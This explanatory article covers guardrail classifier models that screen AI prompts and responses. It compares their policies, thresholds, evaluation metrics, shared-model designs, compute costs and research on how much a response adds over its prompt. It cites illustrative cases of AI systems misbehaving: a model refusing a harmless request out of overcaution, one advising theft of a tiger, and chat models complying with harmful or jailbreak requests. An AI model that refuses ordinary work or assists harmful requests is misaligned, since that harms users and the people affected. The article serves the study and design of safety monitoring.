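# Using One Guardrail Model to Check Both Prompts and Responses

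## What does a guardrail model judge before and after an answer?

A guardrail model is a classifier that screens what users send to an AI system and what the system sends back. It runs alongside the system it protects, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, and takes no part in the conversation. Artificial Analysis, in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, says the model's only job is to decide whether a piece of content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks.

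An operator can use a guardrail model at two points. In the prompt check, the model classifies the user's message before the system answers. In the response check, it classifies the system's answer, usually with the user's message as context. Some products use only one check, but many operators use both, often with the same model.

### The path from user to answer

Amazon's cloud service is a typical case. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail first evaluates the user's message. If it flags the message, the service discards the main model's output and sends the user a preset notice. If the message passes, the guardrail then evaluates the main model's answer. If it flags the answer, the service replaces it with a preset notice or masks the sensitive parts. If the answer passes, the user receives it unchanged.

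If the guardrail blocks a prompt, AWS charges only for evaluating that prompt. If it blocks the response instead, the customer also pays for generating the response and evaluating it.

Microsoft's equivalent differs in some details. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt produces an error, and a blocked answer normally comes back empty, with a code giving the reason. But many chat products stream the answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. The text keeps appearing until the filter detects a violation, so the user may already have read the opening. If the filter is down, the request goes through unfiltered.

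### Policies, scores and thresholds

A guardrail model needs a policy, a document that defines what counts as unsafe, before it can judge whether text is safe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Meta's guardrail model of that name, divides the policy into a list of risk categories and a set of guidelines that define what is unsafe within each. The "Criminal Planning" category, for instance, covers statements that encourage crimes such as arson, kidnapping or theft, or that could help people plan them.

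Most of the difficulty is in the guidelines that define a violation. Artificial Analysis wrote a sample policy that separates a request for harmful content from a "benign mention", which is a sensitive topic raised for education, news, fiction or prevention. Under that policy, asking how to build a pipe bomb is a violation, but asking about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history is not. Developers usually fix a model's policy during training, but some models accept a new one with each request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two such models, which classify user messages, answers or whole chats.

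Llama Guard is a language model whose output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe". Before producing that word, it assigns a probability to each possible choice, and the probability of "unsafe" serves as the text's score. The operator picks a threshold and flags everything above it, a step that Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* model page describes for a later version. A text with a score of 0.7 passes at a threshold of 0.8 but is flagged at 0.5.

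Some products use grades instead of probabilities. Microsoft's filter grades content as safe, low, medium or high severity, with the default threshold at medium. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team adds a "controversial" grade between safe and unsafe, for content that some reasonable policies would allow and others would prohibit. That grade counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

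### Two tasks with two different targets

The two checks look like one task on two texts. Formally they are different. Let p be the prompt and r the response. The prompt label, y_p, is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is not. The response label, y_r, is 1 if the answer actually given is harmful. Following Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, with slightly altered notation, the prompt check is a function C_p and the response check a function C_pr:

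C_p(p) ≈ y_p

C_pr(p, r) ≈ y_r

The response check has more evidence, since it receives r as well as p. It also judges something different, because the response label depends on which system answers, while the prompt label does not. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help in case the user is locked out of their own network, while another starts listing steps, so the same prompt leads to two different response labels.

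Prompt and response checks would have different targets even if they had the same input. A response check run before the system has written anything has only the prompt to work from, just like a prompt check, but it still estimates how this particular system will behave. If the system reliably declines requests to break into Wi-Fi networks, the response check should return a low score for such a request, even though the request is plainly harmful.

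Inan and colleagues introduce their model with the reverse case, a harmless request with a harmful answer. A user asks, "How do you buy a tiger in America?" and the system advises going to the zoo and stealing one. The question is safe because it concerns a purchase, and an ordinary answer would discuss permits and the law. The system's answer recommends theft, which falls under Criminal Planning. Llama Guard is expected to label the user's message "safe" and the reply "unsafe", with the code for that category. A prompt check that blocked the question would be wrong, because only the answer is harmful.

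Inan and colleagues' annotated dataset has 13,997 prompt-response pairs, with 6,769 unsafe prompts and 7,447 unsafe responses, so at least 678 pairs combine a safe prompt with an unsafe response. This count is a poor guide to how common such pairs are in live traffic, because the team took prompts from a dataset about harmlessness and deliberately generated a mix of cooperating and refusing answers.

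The labels are human or machine judgements, and not all dataset builders define them the same way. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, the paper on a guardrail model from the Allen Institute for AI, told annotators to judge the request and the answer separately, without using one to judge the other. Agreement among three annotators was still only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for responses, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Mishra and colleagues instead ask whether the response complies with a malicious intent, which requires reading the prompt.

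*Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, first labels the conversation as a whole. If the conversation is unsafe, the prompt inherits that label, either because the prompt itself is unsafe or because it drew an unsafe answer from the model. The response does not inherit the label, since it may be a refusal. By this rule, the tiger question would count as an unsafe prompt. This seems to blur the distinction the tiger example is meant to show, and "prompt label" can therefore mean different things in different datasets.

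### Four combinations

Since each side can be safe or unsafe, an exchange can turn out in four ways.

| Prompt | Response | Example | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | How to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program), answered with the command | Let both through |
| Safe | Unsafe | The tiger question, answered with advice to steal one | Let the prompt through, block the answer |
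| Unsafe | Safe | The Wi-Fi question, declined | Block the prompt, or deliver the refusal |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The Wi-Fi question, answered with steps | Block the prompt; failing that, block the answer |

An operator could reasonably either block the declined Wi-Fi request at the prompt check or let it through to the main model. Blocking it avoids generating an answer and gives an attacker fewer attempts at the main model. Letting it through gives the user a refusal that may contain something useful, such as the offer to help with their own network. An operator might also choose to block only the most serious categories. The prompt check, which sees only the prompt, must treat the two Wi-Fi exchanges the same way because their prompts are identical.

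Only the response check can catch the problem in the tiger exchange. Artificial Analysis describes a similar case in which an agent that generates images or video can produce something inappropriate even when the request is benign.

The safe-safe row also includes a failure that neither check can detect. Rao and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to cut through the noise to find the truth, and the system refuses, saying this might involve getting around protected information. Both the request and the refusal are harmless, but the user still gets a bad answer. For this reason, WildGuard has a third output that records whether the response is a refusal.

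### Counting the errors

Anyone comparing guardrail models needs a way to count their mistakes. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, collect the standard formulas, and all of them start from four counts. Take an invented test set of 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful, and a model at some fixed threshold:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
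|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags (80 / 100 = 0.80). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (45 / 900 = 0.05). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (80 / 125 = 0.64). More than a third of the flagged items are harmless, even though the model flags only one harmless item in twenty, because there are nine times as many harmless items as harmful ones.

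F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so high recall alone does not produce a good F1. A model that flagged all 1,000 texts would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, and its F1 would be 0.18.

All these figures are for one threshold. With a stricter threshold, the same model might flag only 50 of the harmful texts and 10 of the harmless ones, for a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.83. With a looser one, it might flag 95 harmful texts and 300 harmless ones, for a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.24. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives the precision-recall curve. The area under this curve is the AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect model. Inan and colleagues chose this measure partly because the curve helps an operator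 pick a threshold. It requires a score for each text, so they could not compute it for GPT-4 or Microsoft's service, which returned no probabilities.

The last quantity is the base rate, the share of items that are harmful, here 10%. It is a property of the data, but it affects the model's scores. If only 1% of 10,000 texts were harmful, a model with the same recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.05 would flag 80 harmful texts and 495 harmless ones, and its precision would fall from 0.64 to 0.14. AUPRC also depends on the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier show that a classifier guessing at random has an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

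Prompts and responses in the same test set can have very different proportions of harmful examples, which affects any comparison between the two checks. In the test set that Rao and colleagues built, 810 of 1,756 labelled prompts are harmful (46%), against 299 of 1,766 responses (17%). A model that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.63 on the prompts and 0.29 on the responses. A guardrail model that scores higher on prompts than on responses is therefore not necessarily better at checking prompts.

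### One model or two

An operator can check prompts and responses with one model or use a separate model for each. Sharing one model is easy to set up because it can switch between the tasks with a change in its instructions. It is harder to establish whether a shared model is less accurate than separate ones.

A fair test would compare a shared model with separate prompt and response models of similar size, trained on the same data. It would set thresholds so that the models being compared had the same false positive rate on each task, then report recall for prompts and responses separately, since an average could hide a loss on one of them. It would also need to run the whole pipeline and count the harmful answers that reach users and the harmless exchanges that get blocked, because two checks with good recall add little to each other if they miss the same attacks.

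## How can one model do both checks, and what does that save?

A shared model's input has to indicate whether it should judge the request or the answer, unless the model treats every text alike. Developers do this in several ways, which differ in how much of the setup the two checks share. This affects what an operator saves.

### One classifier for any text

The simplest shared model ignores who wrote the text. Mistral AI's guide to its moderation service, *Moderation & Guardrailing*, describes an endpoint (an address to which programs send requests) that takes raw text, as a string or a list of strings, and returns a score from 0 to 1 for each risk category. In the guide's example, a sentence about planning to take over the world scores 0.97 for dangerous and criminal content. The endpoint has no field for the author's role, so the sentence would score the same whether a user or a chatbot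 had written it. An operator can therefore use the same setup to check the user's message before generation and the answer afterwards.

Some of the category definitions suit a model that checks both prompts and responses. The health category covers text that "contains or tries to elicit" detailed medical advice, so one definition applies to both the request and the answer. The jailbreaking category covers attempts to get around a model's safety rules, which normally come from users.

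Scoring an answer on its own is unreliable because many answers make sense only next to the question. "Yes, about twice that much will do it" is harmless after a question about flour and dangerous after a question about sleeping pills, but it gets the same score in both cases if the question is left out. Mistral AI has a separate endpoint for conversations. It also lets customers declare guardrails inside an ordinary request to its chat models, but these check only the input, so checking the answers too requires a separate call to the moderation service.

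### Naming the role in the instruction

Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard partly because the moderation tools of 2023 did not distinguish between the risks posed by users and those posed by AI systems. Because users mostly ask for information and AI systems mostly provide it, the team treated checking prompts and checking responses as separate classification tasks for a single model.

Llama Guard's input consists of a task line, the policy, the conversation and the required output format. For a prompt check, the task line asks for unsafe content in "User" messages, and the closing instruction asks for an assessment of "User". For a response check, "Agent" replaces "User" in both places. The conversation ends with the user's message in a prompt check and also includes the answer in a response check. The policy and the output format stay the same. In both checks, the operator reads the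 score from the first output token (a token is a word or part of a word), as described earlier, so one threshold rule can work for both.

The role word matters most when the input includes the answer, because an exchange like the one about the tiger needs a different output for each role. Inan and colleagues trained the model on both kinds of task and report that changing the wording took little extra effort.

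Qwen3Guard-Gen, the version of Alibaba's model that classifies complete texts, follows the same approach with larger differences between the checks. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the instruction for a response check includes criteria for recognising a refusal, and the output has an extra line that records whether the answer is one. The instruction for a prompt check has neither. The policy differs too, because the jailbreak category applies only to prompts. If a jailbreak succeeds, the model is supposed to file the answer under whatever harm it does, such as violence or illegal acts. (A sister model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks answers while the main model is still writing them.)

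### Several verdicts in one pass

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard-Gen judge one message per call. WildGuard's instruction always contains three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful. The request and the answer go in slots below the questions, and the model outputs all three verdicts together. An operator who has no answer yet can leave the answer slot empty, as Artificial Analysis did in its benchmark, which tested guardrail models only on prompts.

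Such broad coverage was unusual in 2024. Rao and colleagues compared WildGuard with ten other tools. Five judged harm in both prompts and responses, four judged it only in responses, and one detected only refusals. Of the ten, only GPT-4, a general-purpose model that the team prompted to act as a classifier, covered all three tasks.

Combining the verdicts can lose information. Artificial Analysis reproduces the template of NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard, which calls for separate safety ratings for the user's message and the response, but a single list of violated categories. If both messages are unsafe and the list contains "violence" and "fraud", the output does not show which category belongs to which message.

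*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of model to produce several verdicts. The models described so far in this part are decoders, which process text from left to right and write their output one token at a time. GLiGuard is a bidirectional encoder, which processes the whole input at once, with every token able to influence every other, and writes no text.

The operator supplies a list of tasks as part of GLiGuard's input. Each entry has a name, such as "prompt safety classification", followed by its possible labels, and the text to be judged comes after the list. The text can be a prompt, a response or a pair. The model then works as follows:

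1. The encoder processes the task list and the text together, producing a vector (a row of numbers) for every position in the input.
2. The program picks out the vectors at the positions that mark the labels. Because the encoder has processed everything together, the vector for "unsafe" already reflects the text.
3. A small classifier turns each label's vector into a score.
4. For a task with exactly one right label, such as safe or unsafe, the program converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes the highest. Where several labels may apply, as with categories of harm, it gives each its own probability and keeps those of at least 0.5.

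The available tasks are safety, refusal, 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. An operator can request just prompt safety before generation, then response safety and refusal afterwards. All the tasks in a request share the encoder's work, so each additional task needs little extra computation.

The verdicts can also override one another. In the configuration used for the main results, GLiGuard counts a text as unsafe if either the safety label or any harm category indicates a problem. For prompts, this rule raised the average F1 from 87.0 to 87.7, with gains on two sets of plainly harmful requests and a four-point loss on OpenAI's moderation dataset. For responses, which the model checks with the same weights, the average stayed at 82.7.

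### Supplying the policy with each request

Some guardrail models let the operator write the policy at run time and specify in it which message to judge. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* shows that the operator puts the policy in the system message (which normally holds a chatbot's standing instructions) and the text to be judged, whoever wrote it, in the user message. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its prompt tests includes an instruction to classify only the user's message. An operator could write a second policy for answers and send it to the same model.

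IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 takes a single criterion, such as "the user message contains personal information", and returns yes or no. The criterion goes in a block after the conversation, according to *Granite Guardian 4.1*, a page from Ollama, which makes a tool for running models locally. The block's standard scoring line refers to the "last assistant's text". Artificial Analysis kept this line in its prompt check and relied on the criterion to specify the user's message.

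IBM calls checking prompts, responses and conversations "fundamentally different use cases", although one model handles all of them. Among the model's built-in criteria, jailbreaking applies to a user's prompt, while "harm engagement" (going along with a harmful request) and "evasiveness" (avoiding a request without good reason) apply to a response.

Mistral's Shieldstral turns every check into a yes/no question. Its input consists of an instruction, a question and a document (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, *Shieldstral*, 2026). The document can be a prompt, a response, both, or an image with optional text. In one training example, a user asks about making a weapon at home and the assistant refuses. The yes/no question is whether the response promotes physical violence, and the correct answer is no. Asking about the user's request instead would require a different judgement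 of the same document.

Shieldstral's score compares the model's raw outputs for "yes" and "no", written z_yes and z_no:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The result is between 0 and 1, and the default threshold is 0.5. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* lists refusal detection among the tasks the same weights can perform when given a different question.

*SingGuard* (2026) describes another policy-reading model, whose task definition ties the verdict to the rules the operator supplies, so a harm that no rule covers may still count as safe. An operator who writes a policy for requests and reuses it for answers could therefore miss harms that occur only in answers.

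The distinction between fixed and adjustable policies is not sharp. Calvi and colleagues class WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 as models whose policy is not meant to change at run time. But the original Llama Guard took its policy as a list of categories in the input, and Inan and colleagues trained it to follow that list. In some training examples, they deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe", so the right output depended on which categories were listed. They also report success applying the model to new policies without retraining.

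### What the two checks can share

"Using the same model" can refer to four different things, and an operator can decide on each of them separately.

Each check uses *weights*, an *input template*, a *policy* and a *threshold*. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. An operator who uses the same weights for both checks stores and runs only one model. The input template is the fixed text around the content, including any role word.

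All the models in this table use one set of weights for both checks, but they differ in the rest.

| Model | Template | Policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's raw-text endpoint | Identical | Same fixed categories | Adjustable threshold for each category |
| Llama Guard | Role word changes | Same list, which the operator can edit | Operator's threshold on the score |
| WildGuard | Identical, with the answer slot empty or filled | Fixed in training | Labels |
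| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Separate instructions | Same, plus a jailbreak category for prompts | Strict or loose mode |
| GLiGuard | Task list changes | Fixed set of tasks and labels | Highest-scoring label, or 0.5 for each category |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Policy, then content | Operator's text | Label with written reasoning |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Conversation, then criterion | Built-in or operator's criterion | Yes or no |
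| Shieldstral | Question, then content | Operator's text | 0.5 by default, on a continuous score |

An operator could run Llama Guard with one policy but a threshold of 0.8 for prompts and 0.5 for answers. Both checks would still share one model, and the second threshold would take up no extra memory. An operator with separate models could also give both the same written policy. Some deployments do use different weights for the two checks, but readers can infer little from that about whether the policies differ.

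The four are not perfectly independent, because changing the instruction between the two checks could have much the same effect as changing the threshold. Shieldstral's instruction can specify strict, moderate or lenient judgement. Calvi and colleagues trained the model with strict wording on jailbreak data and lenient wording on response-quality data, so that the wording would affect how strictly it judges.

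An operator could also keep one large model in memory and add a small LoRA adapter for each check, which would allow some specialisation without storing a second full model. A LoRA adapter is a small set of additional weights that a developer trains on top of an existing model. IBM offers these adapters for Granite Guardian.

### Memory and upkeep

Sharing saves the most memory when the model is large. At 16-bit precision, each parameter (one of the learned numbers) takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB for its weights. Two separate models of that size need 32 GB, so sharing one saves 16 GB. These figures leave out the working memory for the texts being checked, which grows with traffic and is still needed with a shared model.

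The saving may not matter for smaller models. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, which take up about 6 GB at the same precision, and Mistral AI says it runs on a single 16 GB graphics processor. A second model that size would bring the weights to 12 GB, which might still fit on that processor if the texts were short. GLiGuard's 0.3 billion parameters take up about 0.6 GB, so two models that size would need 1.2 GB, less than a tenth of the memory for one 8-billion-parameter model.

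An operator with 16 GB of memory for guardrail models could hold either one shared model with 8 billion parameters or two specialised models with 4 billion each. Comparing the shared model with two separate 8-billion-parameter models shows the memory saved by sharing, but it leaves out the option of using two smaller models.

At high traffic, one processor can't handle all the requests, so the operator has to run several copies of the model anyway. Sharing can still save processors because any copy can do either check. Suppose that at peak times prompt checks need 1.3 processors and response checks need 1.5. Separate models would require two processors each, or four in total, while a shared model would need 2.8, which rounds up to three. The saving comes only from using spare capacity, since the number of texts to classify is the same in both cases.

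Sharing one model also reduces some of the upkeep, because a team can maintain one training set, one policy text and one release. The saving on the training set is smaller than it may seem, since a developer could also train two separate models on the same dataset, such as Llama Guard's.

With a shared model, an operator has only one model to install and monitor, but every new version has to pass the tests for both checks. Retraining the model to fix a problem with responses may also change how it handles prompts. Mistral AI warns that customers who rely on its raw scores may have to recalibrate when it improves the underlying model. If both checks share a model, one update could mean resetting the thresholds for both. An operator with separate models could update the response check without changing the prompt check.

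### Measured speed

Zaratiana and colleagues timed GLiGuard against three larger guardrail models on one NVIDIA A100 processor. The table gives the time per text in milliseconds for three input lengths.

| Model | Parameters | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8 billion | 426 | 428 | 486 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 4 billion | 421 | 428 | 454 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 27 billion | 85 | 138 | 314 |
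| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 26 | 32 | 73 |

GLiGuard was over 16 times as fast as Qwen3Guard-8B on the shortest inputs and 6.6 times as fast on the longest. With texts in batches of four, GLiGuard processed 133 per second, while Qwen3Guard-8B processed 8.2.

Size explains only part of the difference in speed. ShieldGemma-27B, a guardrail model from Google, has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3Guard-8B but was faster at every input length. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute this to its output, which is a single yes or no, while Qwen3Guard writes several words of structured text. Halving Qwen3Guard's size made almost no difference to its speed, and an input 16 times as long added only 60 milliseconds, so most of its time seems to go into writing the verdict.

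GLiGuard scored slightly lower on average than Qwen3Guard-8B, with a mean F1 of 87.7 versus 88.7 on five prompt benchmarks and 82.7 versus 84.1 on four response benchmarks. The differences were much larger on some individual benchmarks, and they went in both directions. On responses from XSTest, which tests whether a model wrongly flags harmless material that looks dangerous, GLiGuard scored 74.3 and Qwen3Guard-8B scored 92.1. On SafeRLHF, another response benchmark, GLiGuard led by 84.5 to 70.5.

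Qwen3Guard and GLiGuard are both shared models, so these measurements do not show how much time a shared model saves. But they suggest that an operator short of computing power may gain more by choosing a small model, or one that outputs a single word, than by replacing two large models with one.

Models that write out their reasoning are among the guardrails that need the most computing. When Calvi and colleagues tested several models on categories that differed from those in Shieldstral's training data, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 94.1 and Shieldstral reached 91.3. But gpt-oss-safeguard writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict, while Shieldstral outputs one token. OpenAI says that in some recent launches up to 16% of its total computing went to safety reasoning. To limit this, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a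 closer look. This setup requires more than one model even when a single reasoning model checks both prompts and responses.

### Why blocking early takes a second call

Artificial Analysis notes that one guardrail model can score the prompt and the response in a single call instead of two. But that call can't run until the main model has generated the response, so the operator can no longer save that compute by blocking the prompt.

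Even with a shared model, an operator who wants to block harmful prompts before generation needs two calls, one for the prompt and one for the answer. A single combined call works if the operator is willing to generate every answer and hold it back until the check finishes. It also works for labelling stored conversations, where there is nothing left to block.

Simple arithmetic shows when the additional call pays for itself. Let g be the cost of one guardrail call, G the cost of generating an answer, and b the share of prompts that the prompt check blocks. Assume that all guardrail calls cost the same. The average cost per request is then:

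Two calls: g + (1 − b)(G + g)

One combined call: G + g

The guardrail model checks every prompt, and the system generates and checks an answer only if the prompt passes. Let b be the fraction of prompts blocked, G the compute needed to generate an answer, and g the compute needed for one guardrail call. Making two guardrail calls uses less compute on average than checking the prompt and response together in one call after generation when b is greater than g / (G + g).

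If generating an answer costs 19 times as much as a guardrail call, a separate prompt check lowers the total cost only if it blocks more than 5% of prompts. At exactly 5%, 1,000 requests take 1,950 guardrail calls and 950 answers when the prompt and response are checked separately, and 1,000 of each when one call checks both. The 950 extra guardrail calls cost the same as the 50 answers they avoid. A guardrail model that reasons at length costs more relative to an answer, so the prompt check has to block a larger share of prompts. If the guardrail call made up 16% of the cost of a request under the combined design, the prompt check would have to block more than 16% of prompts.

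Few ordinary products are likely to receive that many harmful requests, so a compute-heavy prompt check will often use more compute than it saves. An operator may still want one because it keeps attacks away from the main model. The operator could also use a model that needs less compute for the prompt check, but then the two checks would no longer share weights.

Making two guardrail calls doesn't necessarily double the delay. Artificial Analysis points out that the prompt check can often run at the same time as the main model, so users don't notice the delay it adds. If the check flags the prompt, the operator stops the generation and loses only the text already written. Users are more likely to notice the delay from the response check, because the operator may have to hold back text until the check finishes.

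A combined call can also change the prompt verdict. When WildGuard's input includes the answer, its verdict on the prompt depends on both texts and may differ from the one the same model would have given before the answer was generated.

### Reusing work between the two calls

The two calls overlap because the response check usually includes the user's message, which the prompt check has already processed. A shared decoder can sometimes reuse that work. Since it processes text from left to right, its internal results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The server can cache these results and reuse them for any later input that begins with exactly the same tokens. The model has to process everything from the first difference onward.

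The position of the role instruction therefore affects how much computation the response check can reuse. Llama Guard's template puts the role in its opening line, before the policy and the conversation. The inputs for the two checks differ at that word, so the response check cannot reuse the prompt check's computation on the user's message. It can still reuse the computation on the policy text from earlier response checks, because their inputs began the same way.

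Suppose a policy takes up 500 tokens, the conversation so far 3,000 and the new answer 300. Llama Guard's template names the role both before and after the conversation, so even with the policy already in the cache, the response check has to process about 3,300 tokens. If the template named the role only after the conversation, the check could reuse the first 3,500 tokens and process little more than the 300 in the answer. An operator could make this change but would have to test whether it reduced accuracy, because Inan and colleagues trained the model with the role in both places.

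Granite Guardian's template puts the conversation first and the criterion last. The response check can reuse the prompt check's processing of the conversation up to the end of the user's message, then process only the answer and the criterion. But the model has to process the criterion again on every call, because a different conversation comes before it each time. This order suits long conversations and short criteria.

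WildGuard's template allows both kinds of reuse. It opens with the same instruction for every user and both checks, and it puts the user's message before the answer slot. That slot is empty in a prompt check and filled in a response check, so the two checks of the same message have identical input up to the start of the answer.

Shieldstral puts its question before the document, so if the prompt and the response are checked with different questions, the two inputs stop matching before the document begins. Using the same general question for both checks would extend the match into the document only if the document also started the same way each time. In training, Calvi and colleagues used the bare text for prompts on their own, but usually put a label such as "User" before a prompt paired with a response.

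GLiGuard cannot reuse its work on the user's message when it checks the answer. It is a bidirectional encoder, so every token can influence every other, and adding the answer changes the results for the user's message too. The model therefore has to process the whole text again. This may hardly matter, since processing 1,024 tokens takes 73 milliseconds.

A cache removes the time spent processing repeated input but not the time spent writing the verdict, so it helps most with a large model, a long conversation and a one-word output. In the timings, going from 64 to 1,024 tokens added 229 milliseconds for ShieldGemma-27B but only 60 for Qwen3Guard-8B. A cache requires both checks to run on the same weights, because separately trained models produce different internal results even for identical text.

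## How much does the response reveal that the prompt does not?

A response check examines what the system wrote, while a prompt check meant to catch harmful answers has to predict them. Seeing the answer therefore helps more when the system is less predictable.

### The best forecast from a prompt

Let q be the probability that a given system answers a given prompt harmfully. It is often neither 0 nor 1, because most systems choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and to instructions the next. Suppose a guardrail model gives the prompt a score s between 0 and 1, and its error is the squared difference between s and the response label. Averaged over many answers to that prompt, the error is:

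q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (s − q)² is zero when s equals q, so the best score is the probability q itself. The term q(1 − q) remains whatever the score, because the prompt does not show which answer the system will give. A response check can remove that error by reading the answer.

If the system responds harmfully to a prompt 40% of the time, scoring the prompt 0.4 gives an average squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for always scoring it 0 ("safe") and 0.60 for always scoring it 1 ("unsafe"). If the system responds harmfully 1% of the time, the best score has an error of about 0.01, so reading the response adds little on average.

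In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answer each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using four temperatures (the setting that controls randomness) and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts did not always get the same outcome, which could be refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Some of the variation is noise from the model that judged the answers, but the outcomes varied more at higher temperatures. An operator can therefore change q for the same model and prompt by changing the temperature.

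Replacing the model can change q far more, so a forecast fitted to one model may be wrong for its successor. Ordinary prompt checks predict the prompt label, which stays the same, so they need no retraining when the operator switches models.

A forecaster that knows the system well can predict its responses better than these examples may suggest. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four large models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. Across 300 requests on sensitive topics, with paraphrases, accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy fell to 56–79% on requests that a model refused only some of the time. Few requests got such mixed responses, and almost none were refused about half the time.

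So for many prompts q is probably close to 0 or 1, at least for large models and plainly worded requests. But Gondil tested refusals, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. The system was also predicting its own behaviour, which it can do much better than a small guardrail model that has never seen its answers.

### Seven models, one set of prompts

Mishra and colleagues tested how much prompt labels and response labels differ when several systems answer the same prompts. They collected about 6,000 prompts from four public sources. AdvBench supplied clearly harmful instructions, and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, supplied ordinary requests. The other two sources, deepset and xTRam1, contain both benign prompts and prompt injections, texts that try to override a system's instructions. Of all the prompts, 53% were labeled malicious.

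Seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families answered every prompt once. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. After the team dropped 56 prompt-response pairs without a clear verdict, 41,944 remained, of which 1,535 (3.66%) were harmful.

The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, barely above chance. The low agreement mostly reflects how rarely these models gave harmful answers. If 53% of prompts are malicious and under 4% of answers are harmful, the labels must disagree on at least 49% of the pairs, which caps agreement at about 50.7%.

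By the same totals, nearly all of the 1,535 harmful answers followed a prompt labeled malicious, and at most about 60 followed one labeled benign. A prompt check that reproduced the labels perfectly would have prevented at least about 96% of the harmful answers, but it would have blocked about 14 safe answers for each harmful one. The judge's question partly explains why so few benign prompts led to harmful answers, since the advice to steal a tiger might not count as complying with a malicious intent.

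Two people also labelled a sample of 1,050 pairs. On that sample, the prompt labels agreed with the judge on 62.8% of pairs and with the two people on 61.1% and 57.4%, so the judge alone does not explain the gap between prompt and response labels. The higher agreement on this sample is weak evidence about the full corpus, though, because the judge marked 15.5% of the sample as harmful, over four times the corpus rate.

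The differences between models are better evidence that the answer matters. Only 509 prompts (8.5%) drew a harmful answer from any of the seven models. Of those, 159 drew one from exactly one model, and only 18 (3.5%) from all seven. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful answers and no other model did. The share of harmful answers ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B.

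If a prompt check blocked exactly these 509 prompts, about 73% of the blocks would prevent a harmful answer when the responding model is Gemma 3 27B, but only about 18% would when it is Qwen 2.5 14B. The average across all seven models is 43%.

Some of the variation between models may be due to chance. Each model answered each prompt once, and Larsen's results suggest that a second round would change some of the outcomes. If only one model gave a harmful answer to a prompt, two others might do so in that second round, or none might.

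### Classifiers with and without the answer

Mishra and colleagues next measured how much the response helps a classifier. They fine-tuned five existing classifiers on pairs of prompts and complete responses, then tested them on 6,998 new pairs, once with the response and once without it. Both times, the classifiers had to predict the response label. The table gives the AUPRC, which would be about 0.036 for random guessing.

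| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and response |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 (ProtectAI's injection detector) | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |

All five classifiers did better with the response. For the four other than Llama Guard, precision rose from between 0.46 and 0.49 to between 0.58 and 0.64. With only the prompt, more than half of the exchanges these four flagged were harmless. Llama Guard with the response did best, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.88.

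Llama Guard's jump from 0.052 to 0.885 overstates how much information the response adds. LAYA, a classifier with an encoder and a small decision head, reached 0.510 from the same prompts, so the prompts hold a good deal of information that Llama Guard did not use. Mishra and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard relies more on the response because its developers built it to check both inputs and outputs. That explanation seems incomplete, since WildGuard also checks both and still reached 0.379 from the prompt.

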